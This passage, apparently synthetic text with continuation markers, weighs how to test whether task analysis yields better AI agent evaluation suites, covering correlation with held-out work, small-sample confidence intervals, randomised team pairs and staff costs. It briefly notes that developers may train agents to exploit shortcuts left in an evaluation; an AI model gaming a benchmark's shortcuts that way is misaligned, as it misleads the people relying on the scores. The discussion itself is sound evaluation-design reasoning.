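| Held-out work | The correlation between agents' scores on a suite and their success in the hidden companies' systems | The usual suite's correlation is as high |

The experts have to make their list before they see either suite. If they used the frame from the task analysis, the team that wrote it would almost certainly win on coverage.

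How well the evaluation predicts performance on the held-out work should count most, because the retailer wants to know how an agent will do in its own system. If task analysis improved coverage but not the prediction of real work, the extra coverage would be a waste of money. An evaluation with fewer shortcuts could still be worth paying for, since developers may train future agents to exploit any that remain.

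With only 12 agents, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.94, so the experiment couldn't distinguish it from 0.6. Almost any sensible suite will also give a high correlation if some agents are much stronger than others. A more informative test would compare pairs of agents of similar strength and count how often the one that scores higher on each suite also does better on the hidden work.

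The organisers would need several pairs of teams, with one team in each pair randomly assigned to use task analysis, because a single pair can't separate the effect of the method from differences between the teams. With six pairs, if the method made no difference, the task-analysis team would come out ahead in every pair only once in 64 experiments on average. Using several teams would also show whether the method produces consistent results. If the task-analysis teams' suites ranked the agents as differently from one another as from the usual suites, the method would have little influence on the rankings.

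Six pairs would need 12,000 hours of work, or £720,000 at £60 an hour, excluding the cost of running the agents. A smaller experiment could give each team 150 hours to test only how well agents check figures. That would cost about £108,000 in staff time, but 150 hours may be too few for the benefits of an analysis to outweigh the time it takes. A negative result would therefore be evidence against using task analysis on small projects, but wouldn't show whether it is worthwhile on large ones.
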